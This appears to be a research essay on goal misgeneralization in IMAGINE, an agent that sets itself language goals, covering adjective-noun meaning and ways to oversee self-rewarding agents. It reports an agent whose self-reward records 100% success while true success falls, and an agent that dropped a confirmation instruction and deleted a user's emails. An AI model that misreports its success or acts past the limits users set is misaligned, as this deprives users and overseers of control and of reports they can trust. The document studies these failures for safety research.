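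| Scene | "The object gets bigger" | "The agent brings it a supply" | "A living thing gets bigger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal given food, which grows | Success | Success | Success |
| Plant given water, which grows | Success | Success | Success |
| Plant given food, which stays the same | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Lamp given food, which stays the same | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Lamp that gets bigger by itself (impossible in Playground) | Success | Failure | Failure |

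More examples of growing animals wouldn't show which of the three readings is right, because all three fit them. Giving food to a plant would show whether "grow" means bringing a supply. An IMAGINE agent can get this evidence indirectly. If it brings food to a red rose, the partner doesn't say "grow any red thing", and the agent records a failure if it already knows that goal.

The agent's behaviour also counts against the supply reading. As it practised, it brought plants more water and less food, which it would have had no reason to do if its goal-achievement function rewarded both. Its attempts to feed furniture don't distinguish between the three readings, because an agent trying to grow a lamp might bring it supplies under any of them.

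Only living things grow in Playground, so no scene there can show whether "grow" means "the object gets bigger" or "a living thing gets bigger". The difference can affect the agent's rewards only after the agent moves to another setting. In a real living room, for example, raising an extendable floor lamp would satisfy the first reading but not the second.

When the training examples fit two readings of a goal, the agent will still behave as if one of them were correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. Its training was consistent with following either colour or shape, but it followed colour and went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

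In a different set of mazes, Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually influenced agents more than colour. How an agent interprets a goal can therefore depend on details of the images and the network that have nothing to do with what a speaker meant.

### Whether "grow any lamp" has a success condition

Colas and colleagues describe "grow red lamp" as grammatical but infeasible. Calling it infeasible assumes that the sentence has a success condition and that no outcome in Playground meets it.

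Philosophers have debated a more extreme kind of sentence, such as "The number two is blue", which Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes several views, the most popular being that such sentences are grammatical but meaningless. Others hold that they have a meaning but express no definite content, or that they have content but are neither true nor false. On another view, they presuppose something false, as "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. A few philosophers have thought them simply false, and Quine dismissed the charge of meaninglessness as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

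These views imply different results for a goal-achievement function. If a goal is meaningless, the function has no correct output. If the goal describes something that is always false, the function is right to return 0 every time. If the goal rests on a false presupposition, the agent should arguably reject it instead of trying it and recording a failure.

Whether "grow any lamp" is a category mistake, like assigning a colour to the number two, depends on what "grow" means, which the training examples didn't settle. If it means "make bigger", the goal has an ordinary success condition, since a lamp has a size, but Playground never allows that condition to be met. If it means the kind of growth that living things undergo, a lamp is the wrong sort of object.

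Whether a phrase sounds wrong also depends on what speakers take for granted. The encyclopedia's example is "The priest is pregnant", which sounds wrong only to people who assume that all priests are men. Similarly, "grow any lamp" would be a sensible goal in a story with living furniture.

### When the whole isn't the overlap of its parts

Playground's noun phrases are unusually simple because each refers to whatever fits all of its words. A "red tree" is anything that is both red and a tree. IMAGINE's goal-achievement function suits such phrases because it checks whether a single object has all the required features.

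In most theories of meaning, the parts of a phrase and its structure determine what the whole phrase means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) calls this the principle of compositionality. It doesn't imply that meanings always overlap, as these phrases show:

| Phrase | What follows |
|---|---|
| Red car | It is a car, a vehicle and a red vehicle |
| Small elephant | It is an elephant and an animal, but not a small animal |
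| Alleged thief | It may or may not be a thief |
| Fake gun | It is usually not a gun |
| Stone lion | It is not a living lion |

The first three examples come from *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), and the last two from *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* (Ross, 2025).

Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, proposes a rule for "fake". A fake P is something that someone intends to resemble a P and that isn't a P. We can compare it with the rule for "red":

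- red P = {x : x is red and x is a P}
- fake P = {x : someone intends x to resemble a P, and x is not a P}

Both rules build the meaning of the phrase from the meanings of its parts, but only the first takes the overlap of those meanings. The rule for "fake" also refers to someone's intention, which Playground's list of types, colours and positions doesn't include.

Word swaps don't account for this. If an agent knew the goals "grasp red lion", "grasp fake lion" and "grasp red gun", IMAGINE's rule could produce "grasp fake gun". If the fake lions the agent had seen were stuffed toys, its goal-achievement function might check for a gun with stuffing.

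Ross found that this effect isn't limited to any particular class of adjectives, so a list of special ones such as "fake" and "counterfeit" wouldn't solve the problem. The effect depends on the noun as well as the adjective. "Stone" is an ordinary description in "stone wall", but a stone lion isn't a living lion.

### How far people agree

A speaker's meaning is a usable standard only if speakers broadly agree. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) compared language models with people on 798 adjective–noun pairs. About 12 people had rated each pair by answering a question such as "Is a homemade cat still a cat?" on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The pairs included 180 that never occur in a very large collection of web text, so these were probably new to both the people and the models.

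People agreed about many of these new pairs, which suggests they worked out the meaning rather than remembering it. They were divided on others, such as "homemade cat", where their ratings were spread evenly over the four answers from "definitely not" to "probably yes". If we group the answers into no, unsure and yes, two random people would give answers in the same group only about three times in eight. An agent that asked one person about a homemade cat would therefore often get an answer that another person wouldn't give.

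People disagree partly because they imagine different situations. A fake crowd of paid actors might count as a crowd, while a fake crowd of painted dummies probably wouldn't. For 28 pairs, people also read short stories that made one answer more natural, and they then mostly agreed. The best models did about as well as people on this task, which is encouraging because agents usually pursue a goal in a particular setting. But the description of the setting has to include the relevant facts, and a list of object properties may leave them out.

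Without a story, the models matched people less well. Ross and colleagues compared the spread of human answers with the probabilities that each model gave to the five answers. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two spreads are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all:

| Source of the answers | Adjectives like "fake" | Adjectives like "homemade" | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
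| Llama 3 70B, the best model | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Llama 3 did very well on the easier adjectives, but for those like "fake", its answers were further from people's than if every answer had been given the same probability. Its spread of answers was reasonably human-like on 75% of the pairs, using a divergence of 0.25 as the cut-off. It performed similarly on new and common pairs, so unfamiliar phrases alone don't explain the difficulty.

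These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. Dhar and colleagues tested four families of older open models on questions such as whether a trenchcoat is a coat and whether a turncoat is. Gemma 2 scored 77% with 2 billion parameters and only 45% with 9 billion. Across their tests, the models' internal states contained usable information about how the words combined, even when the answers were wrong.

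### Reasoning by analogy

One way to interpret a new phrase is to compare it with a familiar phrase that differs by one word. A counterfeit watch is still a watch, so a counterfeit scarf is probably still a scarf. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) tested how far this method can go in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* They chose 96 phrases on which earlier raters had agreed, and asked 143 people to find an analogy for each phrase, if they could, and use it to answer this kind of question.

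People found an analogy for 56% of the questions. In 58% of these analogies, they kept the adjective and changed only the noun, much as IMAGINE does when it swaps a word. For most phrases, the answers resembled those of people who had reasoned freely.

"Homemade money" was an exception. The earlier raters mostly said that it isn't money, but people who used an analogy were much more likely to say that it is, because most homemade things, such as cookies, are genuine examples of their kind. The analogy fails because whether something is money depends on who made it, which isn't true of cookies. Each phrase had at most 12 ratings, too few to show a significant difference for any single phrase. Across all the phrases, though, answers tended to shift more for phrases where fewer people could find an analogy.

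An agent that extends "grow" from animals to plants takes the same risk, because it can't tell from the words alone which parts of the analogy will hold.

### How practice can strengthen a wrong reading

Langosco and colleagues study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

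A few informative examples can greatly reduce the error. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels was enough to do so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But other tasks can require more variety. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

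*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the reward doesn't capture what people want. CoinRun's reward was correct, because the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. An agent that supplies its own reward could have both problems. Its goal-achievement function might reward something other than what a person means by "grow any plant", which would train the policy towards the wrong outcome.

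Suppose IMAGINE's function counted a plant as grown whenever the agent brought it a supply, whether food or water. Only water makes plants grow, so if the agent brought each equally often before practice, its records would show a success rate of 100% while the simulator would show 50%. Practice would give the agent no reason to prefer water. If food were also easier to reach, the policy could drift towards bringing only food, and the true success rate would then fall towards zero while the recorded rate stayed at 100%.

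In IMAGINE, this practice would strengthen the wrong behaviour without directly strengthening the wrong reading, because the function trains only on the partner's descriptions. Practice could even help correct the function, because each time the agent feeds a red rose and the partner doesn't say "grow any red thing", the function could get another example that counts against the wrong reading. But if an agent trained its function on the function's own outputs, each mistake could become training data for further mistakes.

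Brown and Young found some evidence that early goals can persist. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then had every agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. A preference learned in the first stage often survived the second, even for a feature that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the second target's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would tend to value red more and rings less than if the first target had been another colour.

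An agent that already associates "grow" with animals might likewise be slow to learn how plants differ. This is only an analogy, because Brown and Young's agents received correct rewards from outside in both stages. Their experiment shows how early training can shape later goals, but it doesn't test an agent that rewards its own mistakes.

New experience without rewards can also help. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE trained with the coin at the end of the level, then kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards. The paper reports that it generalized to the correct goal. So outside feedback may not always be necessary, although ACE began with a correct reward, which IMAGINE never has for an imagined goal.

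### Readable goals and unpredictable agents

Colas and colleagues argue that IMAGINE makes it easier for people to intervene in a robot's learning, which they consider a key step towards safer and more explainable robots. A person can guide the agent by describing what it has done, without writing a reward function. People can also read the agent's goals, because they are sentences, and its attention vectors give some insight into how it uses the words.

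These are advantages over goals stored as unlabelled numbers. But a readable sentence doesn't reveal the success condition the agent has attached to it. "Grow any plant" looks the same whether the agent's reward function rewards growth or the delivery of food. Colas and colleagues also didn't test human intervention, since the agent's partner was a script that never commented on imagined goals.

Researchers who study open-ended AI, systems that keep producing new things without a fixed final objective, worry more about control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that the designer of such a system influences its products only indirectly. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the incentives the designer actually builds in, and the incentives the resulting agents develop. In biological evolution, the built-in incentive was to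 survive and reproduce, but humans developed desires such as hunger that don't always serve that end.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such divergence as bad. Much of what people value, including justice and creativity, goes beyond reproduction, so it might sometimes be good for agents to go beyond their built-in incentives too. They give examples of both success and failure in steering a complex process. Breeders tamed foxes within 30 generations, while the cane toads that people released in Australia caused great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. So they offer few confident recommendations.

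Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, go further and argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. In the definition they use, a system is novel if, for any later product A′, there is an even later product A* that is harder for an observer to predict:

E[L(M, A′)] < E[L(M, A*)]

M is what the observer knows at a fixed time, L measures the error of the observer's prediction, and E is the average. A check that finds today's products safe therefore can't guarantee that later ones will be safe.

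IMAGINE isn't open-ended in this sense, because anyone can list in advance the sentences its rule will make from the partner's sentences. Its interpretations of them are harder to predict. The argument applies more directly to agents that invent goals with a language model, since nobody can list everything they might propose.

Sheth and colleagues describe an incident involving an agent built with OpenClaw, software for autonomous assistants. The user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting, but it lost this instruction when it compressed its working memory, and began to delete the user's emails. The agent had kept its original task rather than inventing a new goal, but it had lost a condition that was part of what the user meant.

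Sheth and colleagues also address the view, held by some researchers, that open-ended methods can improve safety by generating varied tests that expose a model's weaknesses. They accept that the tests are useful but argue that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. They also discuss the worry that strict controls would remove the benefits of open-ended systems, or wouldn't work at all. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine. This is a position paper, so its arguments rest on definitions and incidents rather than a comparison of safe and unsafe designs.

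### Asking people

The simplest remedy is to have a person approve new goals before the agent practises them. A person could check IMAGINE's 136 sentences in a few minutes and remove "grow any lamp" and "go left right". Checking the about 9,000 descriptions collected by an agent like LMA3 would take much longer. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that constant human input can be too expensive and suggest training a model of people's preferences to replace most of it. *OMNI* (2023) suggests using feedback from people or from AI to update a model of which tasks are interesting, but leaves open how well this would work.

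Asking a person to approve the sentence shows only whether they want the goal. They would approve "grow any plant" without discovering that the agent counts delivering food as success. To find that out, they have to see an outcome and whether the agent judged it a success.

Checking a random sample of verdicts would catch large errors cheaply. If a share e of the agent's rewards for a goal are false, the chance that n random checks all miss the problem is (1 − e)ⁿ. This gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false reward:

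| Share of rewards that are false | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the agent brought plants food half the time and rewarded itself for it, five checks would probably reveal the error. If practice had led it to bring only food, one check would be enough. Smaller errors take more checks to find, and 59 checks for each of IMAGINE's 136 imagined goals would come to 8,024. Pooling the checks across goals would save effort, but it could miss a single goal whose rewards were all false.

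The sample should come mainly from the agent's claimed successes, because even an accurate function can be wrong about most of these when real success is rare. It should also include a few claimed failures, to find successes that the function misses. Phrases such as "homemade cat" need answers from more than one person.

Sheth and colleagues propose that simple automated monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. This would reduce the work for people, but they present it as a direction for research and don't test it. A monitor that shares the agent's misreading would also accept false rewards as correct.

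### Withholding practice

An agent could also postpone a goal when several plausible readings of it lead to different judgments about whether it has been achieved. The agent could detect some of these cases by comparing several goal-achievement functions, as Colas and colleagues proposed. Such differences can also occur within one agent. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts rewards had learned different substitutes for the coin.

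*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related safeguard for agents that propose their own targets. A separate component estimates whether the agent can reach a target and rejects those it can't. The paper argues that this reduces goal misgeneralization by making the agent less likely to pursue problematic targets. Such a component could stop IMAGINE from trying to grow lamps. It wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from bringing food to plants, which is easy to do but misinterprets "grow".

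Another approach is to train agents in situations where a wrong goal would do badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training based on regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. An agent that always runs to the right has little regret in ordinary CoinRun levels but a lot when the coin is elsewhere. The paper proves that training to maximise average reward can produce goal misgeneralization even when it comes close to that objective, while training to minimise the worst expected regret can't. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. For an imagined goal, however, the agent would have to calculate regret from its own reward, and that reward may be the source of the error.

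Postponing every doubtful goal would also have a drawback, because most of IMAGINE's improvement probably came from growing plants, and the examples with animals leave both the method and the meaning of that goal uncertain. It might be better for the agent to use disagreement between the readings to choose what to ask a person. Random checks of "grow any plant" would include many watered plants, about which all three readings agree. Instead, the agent could show a person a plant that received food and stayed the same size, and ask whether it had grown.
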